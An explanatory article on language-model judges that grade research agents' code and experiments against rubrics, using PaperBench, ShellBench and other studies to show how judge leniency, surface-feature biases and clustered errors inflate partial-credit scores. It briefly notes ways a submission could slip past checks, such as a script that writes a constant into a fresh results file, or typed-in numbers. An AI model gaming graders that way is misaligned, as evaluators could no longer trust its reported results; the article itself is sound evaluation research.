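# Leniency and surface-feature biases of language-model judges that grade code and experiments

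## How a language model grades a research agent's work

A research agent is an AI system that writes code, runs experiments and reports the results with little or no human help. Researchers measure how well such agents work with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as reproducing a published paper's experiments, with a procedure for scoring each attempt. The agent hands in a submission, typically a folder of code, scripts, logs, result files and a written report. A simple answer key can't grade such a folder, so many benchmarks divide the task into a long list of requirements, or criteria, called a rubric. A second language model, the judge, decides whether the submission meets each criterion. The partial-credit score is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. End-to-end success is a stricter measure that counts only completion of the whole task.

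A partial-credit score depends on both the agent and the judge. If the judge passes a criterion by mistake, the score rises as much as it would if the agent had met it.

### Why benchmarks use a judge

People could grade a research agent's work, and most researchers would trust them more than a language model, but grading takes them a long time. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark in which agents try to replicate machine-learning papers. In preliminary trials, an expert needed tens of hours to grade the attempt at a single paper because the rubrics are so long. They average 416 criteria per paper, and the team kept splitting requirements until an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under fifteen minutes, so grading a submission could take up to about 104 hours. For a cost comparison, the team assumed only 12 hours at $100 an hour,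 or $1,200, against roughly $66 for their model judge. Testing one agent three times on each of the 20 papers produces 60 submissions, which would take a person 720 hours to grade even at 12 hours each.

Other groups report that human grading took similar labour. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had people label 2,458 pairs, each a model output and one criterion, which took about 500 person-hours, or about twelve minutes a pair. By contrast, the automated judge in *Into the Unknown*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), graded 135 complete research submissions in 63 hours of wall-clock time, or 28 minutes each.

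Mechanical checks cost even less to run, but they need something to check against. In *From Code to Courtroom*, a review of language-model judges in software engineering, He, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out that unit tests take a great deal of human effort to write and set up, and that metrics comparing a program or summary with a reference answer are only as good as that answer. Open research has no reference answer. The tasks of Lee and colleagues come from scientists who each proposed an unpublished follow-up to their own paper. Nobody knows the results yet, so a rubric of conditions that the follow-up must satisfy replaces the reference answer.

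People can grade research agents' work by hand. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce one pinned result from each of 100 papers, and three people graded all 396 runs that started, with one grader per run. The team still used a model for the official grades because it can work through the dozens or hundreds of steps in a run's record within minutes. PaperBench's rubrics are too detailed for human graders to apply, but that detail also lets its score reflect partial progress.

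### PaperBench's task and rubric

PaperBench, released in April 2025, is still the clearest example of the method. It uses 20 papers that were spotlights or talks at the 2024 meeting of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The agent receives the paper and a short addendum of clarifications from its authors, but not the rubric. It must write all the code from scratch, and it may browse the internet but not consult the authors' code or other listed replications. Its submission must include a script, reproduce.sh, that runs everything needed to regenerate the paper's results. The best agent in the original main experiment scored 21.0%. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, a later coding model, includes a version of the benchmark called Paperbench-10 among its tests of AI self-improvement.

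Two research engineers drafted each rubric and one of the paper's authors then corrected it, a process of several weeks per paper. The result is a tree. At the root stands the claim that the submission has reproduced the paper's core contributions; the branches below it divide that claim into narrower ones, and the leaves are the criteria themselves, 8,316 of them across the 20 papers. Every node carries a weight for its importance relative to its siblings, whatever its difficulty. The judge marks each leaf 1 or 0, and every parent then takes the weighted average of its children:

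score of parent = (sum of weight × score over its children) ÷ (sum of the children's weights)

A small invented rubric shows the arithmetic. Suppose that a paper proposes a new training method and claims that it beats an older baseline.

| Branch (weight) | Criterion (weight) | Mark | Share of final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method (2) | The training loss follows the paper's equation (2) | 1 | 0.25 |
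| Method (2) | The code prepares the data as the paper describes (1) | 1 | 0.125 |
| Method (2) | The code includes the baseline (1) | 0 | 0.125 |
| Experiments (1) | The new method has run on every dataset (1) | 1 | 0.125 |
| Experiments (1) | The baseline has run on every dataset (1) | 0 | 0.125 |
| Results (1) | The new method beats the baseline on every dataset (1) | 0 | 0.25 |

The method branch scores (2×1 + 1×1 + 1×0) ÷ 4 = 0.75, the experiments branch (1 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.5, and the results branch 0. At the root, (2×0.75 + 1×0.5 + 1×0) ÷ 4 = 0.5. The submission therefore scores 50% without reproducing the finding, and would score zero on a measure of end-to-end success. Each value in the last column is the product of the leaf's share of the weight at every level up to the root. The single result criterion counts for as much as both experiments together, so counting leaves is a poor guide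 to the score. PaperBench's headline number also weights its 20 papers equally, so the 69 criteria of the smallest rubric carry the same total weight as the 1,963 of the largest.

The invented branches above correspond to the three kinds of leaf criteria, but a real rubric mixes the kinds within a branch. A code development criterion is met if the source code appears to contain a correct implementation of something, such as code that generates one named model's predictions on a test set and scores them by exact match. An execution criterion is met if something has happened, for example if the evaluation code has run on every configuration in a table of the paper and the scores were recorded. A result match criterion is met if the outcome agrees with the paper, for example if the recorded scores fall in every setting when the experimenter removes a particular term from the method.

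Starace and colleagues considered leaving out the code and execution criteria. A rubric made only of result criteria would be valid, because replication means matching the results, but nearly every agent would score close to zero and the benchmark could not measure gradual improvement. A rubric made only of code criteria would also work in principle, since correct code yields the right results when it runs, but they concede that in practice nobody can fully establish that code is correct without running it. The rubrics still contain 3,674 leaf criteria for code, along with 4,076 for execution and 566 for results. The execution total is somewhat misleading because 1,815 of those criteria come from one paper on physics-informed neural networks. Code development is the largest group in 15 of the 20 rubrics.

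### The rerun and the judge

Before any grading, the benchmark's operators copy the submission to a fresh virtual machine with one GPU and run reproduce.sh, which produces a log and any files the script creates. This separates results that the code generates from numbers that the agent typed into a file during its attempt. For result criteria, the judge receives only result files dated after the rerun began, though a script that writes a constant into a new file would still pass this check. A submission without reproduce.sh scores zero on all execution and result criteria. In the original experiments, the script could run for up to twelve hours, but the agents' scripts took five and a half minutes on average, which suggests that most of them attempted little of the papers' experimental work.

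The judge, called SimpleJudge, is an ordinary language model (OpenAI's o3-mini in the main experiments) inside a fixed procedure. For each criterion, the procedure first discards files of irrelevant types. If the remaining files fit into the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, the model receives all of them. Research code often does not fit. In that case, the model first receives the paper, the criterion and a list of the submission's files, and ranks the files by relevance to the criterion. It then receives the top ten files, or fewer if the window fills up sooner. The ranking is based only on file names and folder structure, so the model may never receive a correct implementation if its file has an unhelpful name.

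The model then grades the submission on a single criterion. The prompt contains the paper, the addendum, the selected files, the reproduction script and, for some kinds of criterion, the log. It also includes some of the preceding criteria as context, with an instruction not to grade them. The model must first write down what it expects a satisfactory submission to contain, then describe what the files contain, and then give a score of 0 or 1 with reasons. Its instructions are to "be strict and thorough" and to treat anything missing as a failure. A second model, GPT-4o, extracts the score from the written answer, and the procedure starts again with the next criterion. Grading a whole submission takes around 50 million input tokens (word fragments), or roughly 120,000 per criterion.

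Marking each criterion separately is expensive, but Peng and colleagues found that a judge is less accurate when it marks several in one call. However, a judge that marks criteria separately does not see its earlier verdicts, so it can fail a method's implementation and then pass the experiment that depends on it. PaperBench's rubrics list prerequisites before the criteria that depend on them, but they do not record which criteria depend on which. PaperBench acknowledges this gap and suggests filling it with a dependency graph.

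Newer benchmarks still use narrow yes-or-no questions but change the judge and the scoring. In *ShellBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday computer tasks, the judge is itself an agent that opens the files the tested agent created or changed and grades one criterion per turn. Lee and colleagues also use an agent as judge. Instead of taking a weighted average, both benchmarks require a submission to satisfy every condition. Salunkhe and colleagues instead have their judge give each run a single grade from 0 to 10. When the record doesn't settle a claim, the judge writes scripts to recompute the metric from the saved outputs, but it never reruns the experiment.

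### Terms for a judge's errors

All of these judges work pointwise, grading each submission on its own. In pairwise judging, the model sees two submissions and picks the better one. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) describe the trade-off in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Pairwise comparison can reveal small differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of competitors (nine agents make 36 pairs per task), while pointwise scores are more likely to shift when the judge model changes. The research benchmark Scientist-Bench uses pairwise judging, with a model comparing the agent's paper to the human original. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, the share of AI-written papers judged comparable to the original ranged from 13.64% to 81.82%, depending on the judge model.

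Two rates describe how accurately a judge grades yes-or-no criteria. The true-pass rate, s, is the share of met criteria that the judge marks as met. The false-pass rate, f, is the share of unmet criteria that it marks as met. If a submission meets 100 criteria and misses 300, a judge that passes 95 of the first group and 75 of the second has s = 0.95 and f = 0.25. A judge is lenient if it passes unmet criteria at a higher rate than it fails met ones, which means f is larger than 1 − s. The judge in this example is lenient because f is 0.25 and 1 − s is 0.05.

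Published accuracy figures often don't distinguish lenient judges from strict ones. Peng and colleagues rank judges by balanced accuracy, the average of s and 1 − f. The judge just described reaches 0.85 on that measure, but so does a strict judge with s = 0.75 and f = 0.05, which would grade the same submission very differently. Measuring either rate also requires knowing which criteria the submission really meets, which in practice means using human labels. In the same study, two independent groups of annotators agreed on 90.4% of the items before they settled their differences, so a measured error rate of a few per cent may partly reflect errors in the labels.

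A surface feature is a property, such as length, naming or comments, that can change without changing what the code does. Suppose someone adds the comment "Implements the paper's third equation" above a faulty loss function. The program behaves as before, so a code development criterion about the loss should get the same mark. If the mark changes, the judge graded at least one version wrongly, and an experimenter can tell this without any human label. Such tests are therefore cheaper and easier to interpret than measurements of s and f, though they reveal less about how often a judge is wrong on ordinary submissions.

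### Where the list of biases comes from

Researchers first described several of these biases in models that judged chatbot answers, where the task was usually to pick which of two replies a person would prefer. Zheng and colleagues named three in 2023. The first, position bias, is a tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second. When the team swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%, though some pairs were so alike that people could not have told them apart either. The second, verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers. To test for it, the team padded 23 answers with a rephrased copy of a list they already contained. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 in only 9%. The third is self-enhancement bias, now more often called self-preference. GPT-4 gave its own answers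 a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 25% higher, but both also favoured some other models, and the team said it could not tell from its data whether the effect was real.

The same study found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other, and the use of language models as judges spread. In software engineering, He et al. count one study of such judges from 2023, 15 from 2024 and 26 from the first eight months of 2025. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) adds several biases to the known list, including deference to cited authorities and to majority opinion. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that verbosity bias differs between model families, so a correction tuned to one company's model may not suit another's.

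Experiments are needed to show how far the early findings apply to rubric grading. Judging chat responses is a matter of preference, whereas a criterion about code usually has a right answer. A judge like PaperBench's also sees only one submission at a time, so it can't favor a submission for coming first or second, although the order of the files and of the surrounding criteria can still vary.

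## How judging errors change a partial-credit score

As a running example, suppose a rubric has 100 equally weighted criteria and a submission truly meets 20 of them. The judge has a true-pass rate s of 0.90 and a false-pass rate f of 0.15. These rates are chosen for easy arithmetic, and measured rates vary a great deal between judges and tasks. On average, this judge passes 18 of the 20 met criteria and 12 of the 80 unmet ones. The submission's expected score is therefore 30% instead of the correct 20%, and 12 of those 30 points are for work the agent did not do.

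For the general case, let p be the true share of criteria met. Each met criterion adds s to the expected count of passes and each unmet criterion adds f, so the expected score is

E = p·s + (1 − p)·f

Epidemiologists use this formula to relate the share of people who test positive for a disease to the share who have it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls it the classical misclassification relationship. Rogan and Gladen inverted it in 1978 to recover the true share from the observed one.

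The two kinds of error affect a weak submission's score unequally. In the running example, raising f by 0.10 adds 8 points to the expected score, while lowering s by 0.10 removes 2, because the submission has four times as many unmet criteria as met ones. For an agent that meets 80% of the criteria, the same changes would add 2 points and remove 8.

### Where inflation ends

The table applies the same judge to submissions of different quality.

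| True score | Points for met criteria | Points for unmet criteria | Expected score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | 14.25 | 18.75% | +13.75 |
| 20% | 18 | 12 | 30% | +10 |
| 60% | 54 | 6 | 60% | 0 |
| 80% | 72 | 3 | 75% | −5 |

False passes add (1 − p)·f to the score and false failures take away p·(1 − s). The two cancel when

p = f / (f + 1 − s)

which is 0.15 / 0.25, or 60%, for the stipulated rates. This judge inflates every agent whose true score is below that break-even point and deflates every agent above it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same threshold. Their worked example has a false-pass rate of 0.3 and a false-failure rate of 0.1, which puts the break-even point at 75%.

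A judge is lenient (f > 1 − s) exactly when its break-even point is above 50%. So both lenient and strict judges can inflate or deflate a score, depending on the share of criteria the agent meets. For example, a strict judge with s = 0.75 and f = 0.05 breaks even at about 17%, so it slightly inflates the score of an agent that meets 5% of the criteria.

The formula can be rearranged as E = f + p·(s − f), so the expected score rises linearly with the true score, with a slope of s − f, here 0.75. Two agents with true scores of 20% and 40% have expected scores of 30% and 45%. They stay in the same order, but the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 15 and becomes easier to mistake for noise. Ratios are distorted more than gaps. An agent at 20% meets four times as many criteria as an agent at 5%, but its expected score is only 1.6 times as high, because even an agent that meets no criteria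 has an expected score of 15%.

Balanced accuracy and slope both depend only on s − f, so judges with the same balanced accuracy also have the same slope, but their scores can still differ widely. The strict judge above and a lenient one with s = 0.95 and f = 0.25 both have a slope of 0.70, yet the strict judge would give the submission in the running example 19% and the lenient one would give it 39%.

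### What a low score says about the judge

The expected score E is a weighted average of s and f, with weights p and 1 − p, so E lies between s and f. A judge better than chance passes met criteria more often than unmet ones, so its false-pass rate f can't exceed E. If such a judge gives a large set of submissions an average score of 5%, we can conclude without human labels that its false-pass rate on that set was at most about 5%. This limit applies only to the average false-pass rate, so the judge could still pass nearly every unmet criterion of one rare kind.

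PaperBench's best agent scored 21.0% in the original main experiment, so the average false-pass rate on its submissions, using the benchmark's criterion weights, was at most roughly 21%. This limit applies to the whole grading procedure, including the automatic zeros for a missing reproduction script. Those zeros lower the score without any judgement by the model, so the false-pass rate could have been higher on the criteria that the model did grade.

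False passes can make up most of a low score even when the false-pass rate f is well below its cap. In the first row of the table, the score of 18.75% means that f can be at most 0.1875. The actual f is 0.15, and false passes account for 76% of the credit.

We can also infer almost nothing about s from a low score. An average of 5% could come from a perfect judge and an agent that meets 5% of the criteria, or from an agent that meets half of them and a judge that recognises only a tenth of what the agent got right. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor transaction agents in production, makes a similar point about detection, which is that when a judge reports a rate of 0%, the true rate could be anything until someone collects independent human labels.

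### The leniency model

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in an earlier paper that is also called *Judging the Judges*, describe a judge's errors with two different numbers. They assume that the judge applies the grading criteria correctly with probability P_c. Otherwise its verdict has nothing to do with the quality of the answer, and it passes the answer with probability P+, which they call its leniency bias. A correct answer can pass in either way and an incorrect one only through a guess:

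s = P_c + (1 − P_c)·P+

f = (1 − P_c)·P+

Subtracting the second line from the first gives P_c = s − f, the slope found earlier. Dividing f by 1 − P_c gives P+ = f / (f + 1 − s), the break-even point. The assumed rates give P_c = 0.75 and P+ = 0.6, so the judge grades properly three times out of four and otherwise guesses, passing 60% of items. The expected score is then P_c·p + (1 − P_c)·P+, so guessing pulls every agent's score towards 60%, from above or below.

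The team estimated both numbers from human-graded short answers that nine models gave to 400 trivia questions. Ten of the eleven language-model judges in their table had a P+ above 0.5. The exception was JudgeLM-7B, a model trained specifically for judging, which had a P+ of 0.19. GPT-4 had a P_c of 0.87 and a P+ of 0.69, and Llama-2 70B had a P_c of 0.66 and a P+ of 0.99.

These estimates are a useful summary of a judge's errors, but they aren't evidence that judges guess. The model has two free parameters, so it can reproduce any pair of rates with s above f, whatever caused the errors. As a check, the team correlated P_c with a standard measure of agreement with the human grades. The correlation of 0.98 is weak support, because both quantities are computed from the same counts of right and wrong verdicts.

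The scores of individual models are a better test, because the formula assumes that a judge has the same s and f for all of them. With the estimates for Llama-3 70B (P_c = 0.87, P+ = 0.90), the formula comes within four points of the judge's score for each of the nine models. That is a good fit, although the estimates come from the same data. The formula fails for Gemma 2B, the judge that agreed least with people. Gemma gave the 13B chat version of Llama-2 only 41%, where people gave 56.50% and the formula predicts about 75%. Gemma did nearly close the 29-point gap between two other models, as the formula would suggest. It gave the Llama-2 7B base model 79.75% and GPT-4 80.50%, where people gave 62.50% and 91.50%.

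### When error rates differ between agents

If s and f differ between agents, a judge can widen the gap between two agents' scores or reverse their order. One reason to expect such differences is that better models make less obvious mistakes. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models solved problems with known answers and then judged one another's solutions without seeing those answers. On mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B, so f rose from 0.32 to 0.83. True-pass rates increased only slightly with the strength of the solver. Wrong solutions by weak models often contained contradictions and other visible errors, whereas strong models tended to carry an early mistake through a coherent argument.

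A similar pattern among research agents would favour the stronger ones. Suppose that a second agent truly meets 30% of the criteria in the running example, and that its mistakes are subtle enough to raise f to 0.30. Its expected score is 27 + 21 = 48%, against 30% for the first agent. The gap between the agents grows from a true 10 points to 18, whereas constant rates would shrink it to 7.5.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that judging errors can reverse the ranking of two models. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, using two larger models as judges. In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of both judges put it about 12 points behind. The difference s − f, which statisticians call Youden's J, was only 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma's answers under the two judges,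 compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's. In mathematics, J was generally higher, between 0.40 and 0.67, and the two models were practically tied, but the judges still put Gemma about four points behind. The sizes of these errors may not carry over from exam answers to code or experiments, but the results show that a ranking is safe only if the judge's error rates are similar for the agents in it.

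### Averaging against requiring every criterion

A benchmark can limit the effect of false passes by giving credit only when a submission passes every criterion. *ShellBench* does this. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ranks models by a strict measure that requires a pass on every criterion in its two most serious classes and ignores the rest. It also computes a severity-weighted score with partial credit. *MyPCBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, reports a weighted average alongside a "perfect rate", the share of tasks on which every criterion passes. The two kinds of measure can differ widely. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, the strongest agent satisfied 81% of criteria on average, and leading agents met most of the criteria even on tasks they failed.

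If a submission misses five criteria, the judge in the running example has to pass all five by mistake before the strict rule gives undeserved credit. If its errors are independent, the probability of this is 0.15⁵, or about 1 in 13,000. If the score is instead the average across criteria, each false pass adds credit, and the expected number of false passes among these five is 0.75.

The strict rule also makes false failures more common. If the judge recognizes each met criterion 90% of the time and its errors are independent, a submission that meets all of eight criteria passes with probability 0.90⁸, or 43%. With 20 criteria, the probability is 12%. *ShellBench* also counts a run as not passing if the judge finds any criterion ambiguous.

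### Why errors come in clusters

The figure of 1 in 13,000 is far too optimistic, because a judge's errors on one submission have common causes. The judge reads the same files and often the same report for many criteria. If the report falsely states that every experiment ran, it can mislead the judge on each execution criterion. Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey errors in automated grading in *Checking the Checkers*. They distinguish random errors, which depend only on whether the work is right, from systematic errors, which depend on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. A property present throughout a submission can cause the same error many times.

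Criteria also depend on one another. A judge that accepts a faulty training loss as correct may also credit the experiment that uses it and that experiment's result. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, warns that a simple weighted sum ignores such prerequisites and lets false credit spread.

The prompt is another cause of error that a rubric's items share, since a benchmark normally uses one prompt for the whole rubric. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports experiments on two question-answering datasets, with examples of earlier verdicts in the judge's prompt. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than people's. An equal skew towards rejection had almost no effect.

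Judges may also let a general impression of a piece of work influence every mark, which psychologists call a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this in essay scoring by subtracting the marks a statistical model predicted from each judge's actual marks, then correlating the differences across criteria. The correlation averaged 0.26 over twelve judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Human raters showed about as much halo or more when compared under the same scoring scheme. These values depend heavily on the statistical method, so they are only a rough indication for code. In the main runs of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had judges mark each criterion in a separate call, partly to avoid halo effects, but this can't remove causes that lie in the submission itself.

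Some items mislead almost any model. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without written reasoning, and examined its most confident errors. On those items, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent.

A standard way to model clustered errors is to let the error rate vary from case to case. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) does this for several votes on one question, using a beta-binomial distribution with an intra-class correlation. This correlation is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when they always occur together. The same model works for several criteria of one submission. If f still averages 0.15 but the correlation is 0.25, the chance that all five unmet criteria pass rises to about 1%. With a correlation of 1, it would be 15%.

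Clustered errors don't change the expected partial-credit score, because expected values add whether or not errors are independent, but they do make individual scores less reliable. In the running example, independent errors would give a standard deviation of about 3.5 points around the expected 30%. If the verdicts on met criteria had a correlation of 0.25 with one another, and so did the verdicts on unmet criteria, the standard deviation would rise to about 15 points.

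### Unequal weights

The formula also holds for a weighted rubric if p, s and f all use the rubric's weights. Researchers who count errors without weights can therefore predict the wrong score. In the invented six-criterion rubric for a new training method, the submission missed the baseline's code and run (12.5% each) and the final comparison (25%). If the judge wrongly passes any one of these three, the unweighted false-pass rate is 1/3. If it wrongly passes the code, the weighted rate is 0.25 and the score rises from 50% to 62.5%. If it wrongly passes the comparison, the weighted rate is 0.5 and the score rises to 75%.

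The weight of a criterion can differ between papers as well as within them. PaperBench counts its papers equally, so a mistake on an average criterion in its smallest rubric moves the final score about 28 times as much as one in its largest.

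## How often judges pass work that is wrong

The false-pass rate of 0.15 in the running example is an assumption. Researchers who compared judges' verdicts with human labels or test results found false-pass rates from about 3% to more than 75%, depending on the judge and the work it graded.

### Feedback on student programs

The highest rates come from a study in which judges graded comments on code. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) started with 366 incorrect Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. Fourteen language models each corrected the programs and wrote line-by-line feedback. The same 14 models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled all the feedback from six of the models, almost 6,000 items, and rejected about 7.5% of it. Four-fifths of the rejected items made incorrect suggestions, and the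 rest referred to code that did not exist in the student's program.

Most judges passed over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback, so their true-pass rate s was about 0.96 and their false-pass rate f was at least 0.75. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid items, 53.5%, but had the lowest true-pass rate, 83.8%. Overall accuracy hides this leniency because so little of the feedback was invalid. A judge with s = 0.96 and f = 0.75 gives the right verdict on about 91% of these items, while a judge that passed everything would be right on 92%.

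The judges' prompt contained the assignment, the student's program, the proposed correction and the test results, with instructions to write an analysis before each verdict. It also presented the feedback as the work of a teaching assistant, and its worked example began with a valid item. Either feature might encourage the judges to accept feedback, though the study does not measure these effects and the prompt included a warning that the feedback could be invalid.

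The submission in the running example meets 20 of 100 criteria. At these rates, the judge would pass 19.2 of those 20 and 60 of the 80 unmet criteria, for a score of 79%. On the feedback scores, the same judge would overrate the average model by only two points, because its break-even point of about 95% is close to the true share of valid feedback.

The judge that graded PaperBench can't have been this lenient, because the best agent's low score caps the judge's average false-pass rate at roughly 21%. The difference is probably due to the kind of error being judged. Invalid feedback comes from a capable model that rarely makes mistakes and still sounds plausible when it does, whereas many unmet criteria in a research submission concern work that the agent never attempted. A missing experiment is easier to notice than a wrong explanation of a bug. If this explanation is right, the false-pass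 rate on attempted but faulty work could be much higher than a benchmark's average suggests.

### The minority veto and the regression

Jain and colleagues wanted to estimate each model's precision, the share of its feedback that is valid. A single judge's estimate was off by up to 17.6 percentage points. Surprisingly, the largest error was an underestimate. One judge put Qwen Coder Plus's precision at 75.2%, when it was 92.8% based on human labels.

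A majority vote of the 14 judges reduced the maximum error only to 14.8 points, largely because the judges failed to return a usable label for 9.7% of the items. After the team repaired most of these formatting failures, the maximum error fell to 4.8 points, but the majority still caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. The team's first remedy was a minority veto, which rejects an item if at least four judges reject it. The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid items, passed 95.5% of the valid ones and had a maximum error of 2.8 points. The team needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

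That small error depends on the mix of good and bad work. In the running example, the veto would still give a score of 74%. No voting rule could fully solve the problem, because the judges tend to miss the same items. About 26% of the invalid feedback got past all 14 judges. If their errors were independent and each had a false-pass rate of 0.80, only about 4% would have.

The second remedy estimates the judges' errors and corrects for them. It applies the formula for the expected score to every pairing of a generator i with a judge j:

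share passed = gᵢ·sⱼ + (1 − gᵢ)·fⱼ

Here gᵢ is the generator's precision. The 14 generators and 14 judges provide 196 observed pass rates, from which the regression estimates 42 unknowns: 14 precisions and two rates for each judge. The pass rates alone don't determine a unique solution, even though they outnumber the unknowns, because the formula predicts the same pass rates if every precision shifts and the judges' rates shift to compensate. To remove this ambiguity, the fitting procedure penalises estimates that depart from the values given by human labels, most heavily for the share of invalid items that each judge catches.

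Without labels, the regression's maximum error was 15.8 points. With labels for one generator, its error matched that of the best voting rule, and with labels for five, it fell to 1.2 points. The 1.2 is an average over trials that each used five labelled generators to predict the sixth, so it rests on only six models. Labelling five of the models took about 200 person-hours. The method also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every generator, which Fiedler and Zhou and colleagues found to be untrue in other tasks. It corrects only the overall rate, so a developer still wouldn't know which pieces of feedback were wrong.

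### Generated functions

Most code criteria concern the code itself rather than a comment on it. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, had eight models judge 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions, some written by people and the rest generated by the same eight models. The judges received the task description, the function signature and the candidate code, but no reference solution. The team excluded problems whose tests an empty or dummy function could pass, then compared the verdicts with test results.

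The best judge was GPT-4-turbo, now an old model. In Java, it passed 72% of the functions that passed their tests and 50% of those that failed. In Python, it passed 46% and 35%. By the definition used here, GPT-4-turbo was lenient on Java and strict on Python, yet it would inflate the score in the running example in both languages, to 54% in Java and 37% in Python. The Python scores would also be a poor measure of quality. With a slope of 0.11, an agent that met every criterion would score only 11 points more than one that met none.

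To find out why judges erred, the team examined 15 wrongly passed and 15 wrongly failed functions for each judge. In 37% of the wrong passes, the judge missed a fault, such as the absence of a null check that the description explicitly required. In 32%, it lacked information about other code that a correct solution needed to use, and in 27% the description was ambiguous. PaperBench's judge may also lack needed context when it sees only ten files of a large submission. But missing context can't be the main cause of the errors, because the results were much the same for functions without external dependencies. Among the wrong failures, the most common cause (33%) was hallucination, in which the judge criticised statements that weren't in the code or called a requirement missing when the code met it.

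The judges were much better at catching artificial bugs. Crupi and colleagues took 332 correct functions that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had passed and used a mutation tool to insert a bug in each. Both models rejected at least 88% of the altered functions. GPT-4-turbo rejected 97% of the altered Python functions, compared with 65% of the Python functions that were wrong to begin with.

Some of this success reflects a tendency to reject code whether or not it is wrong. When the team rewrote the same functions without changing their behaviour, GPT-4-turbo rejected 21% of the Java versions and 36% of the Python ones. The test also used only functions that both models had already accepted, which may be easier to judge. Even so, the 61-point gap between 97% and 36% is far wider than the 11-point gap between correct and incorrect Python functions in the main experiment. Inserted bugs therefore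 seem easier to detect than mistakes a model makes while writing code, so experiments that use them may make judges look better than they are.

### A current judge on everyday tasks

*ShellBench* checked a much newer judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, in November 2026. Annotators regraded 290 of its single-criterion decisions without seeing the judge's verdicts, and 278 received a usable human label. The judge passed 12 of the 76 criteria that the annotators failed, and failed 16 of the 202 that they passed. This gives f = 0.16 and s = 0.92, close to the rates assumed in the running example, and an expected score of 31%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.75, compared with 0.21 and 0.10 for GPT-4-turbo in Java and Python.

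The comparison makes the newer judge look better than it should, by an unknown amount, because *ShellBench* consists of everyday agent work and not research code. One task asks the agent to choose a restaurant from conflicting emails, chats and saved web pages, and to name the files behind its decision. A judge can check whether a short note names certain files by reading the note, but to check whether a training loss follows a paper's equation, it has to understand the equation and trace the code.

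The team also sampled passes and fails separately, so the sample doesn't match the benchmark's mix of verdicts, and 12 out of 76 is not the false-pass rate for the whole benchmark. The safety criteria, which ask whether the agent avoided a harmful or prohibited step, allow a rough estimate of the difference. On these criteria, the annotators rejected 3 of the judge's 84 passes and confirmed 10 of its 17 fails, so the judge passed 3 of the 13 unmet criteria in the sample, or 23%. Across the benchmark, 94% of safety verdicts are passes. At the sample's error rates, 1,000 safety verdicts would include about 34 wrong passes and 35 correct fails, which means the judge would pass about half of the unmet safety criteria. This estimate rests on only three wrong passes and could be far off.

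The judge's verdicts were also sometimes inconsistent. When *ShellBench* regraded 40 unchanged submissions several times, six passed on some occasions and failed on others.

### Showing the judge a reference answer

Neither GPT-6.1 Sol in *ShellBench* nor the judges in Crupi and colleagues' study saw a reference answer, and judges may be more generous without one. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that 12 judges gave scores clustered near the top of the scale when they rated single responses to 5,000 prompts without a reference. The paper's explanation, that most responses look strong in isolation, is plausible, but an experiment without a reference can't show how much a reference would have lowered the scores.

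*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested a judge on 500 pairs with known answers. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 when it had neither the reference answer nor relevant background knowledge. Background knowledge raised this to 0.852, and the reference answer alone raised it to 0.919. With the reference, the judge wrongly rejected 4.4% of correct answers. Together with the balanced accuracy, this implies that it passed about 12% of wrong answers.

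Part of that improvement arose because the correct answers in this test repeated the reference, so the judge only had to match them. In summarisation, where many different texts are acceptable, the reference seemed to make the judge flag errors in correct sentences, although the effect was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* concludes that a reference helps when it gives the only acceptable answer and does harm when it is one of many.

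In a research rubric, a result match criterion has a narrow target, so a judge can use the figures in the original paper as a reference. But programmers can satisfy a code development criterion in many ways, and a judge that compared each submission with the original authors' code might fail sound alternatives.

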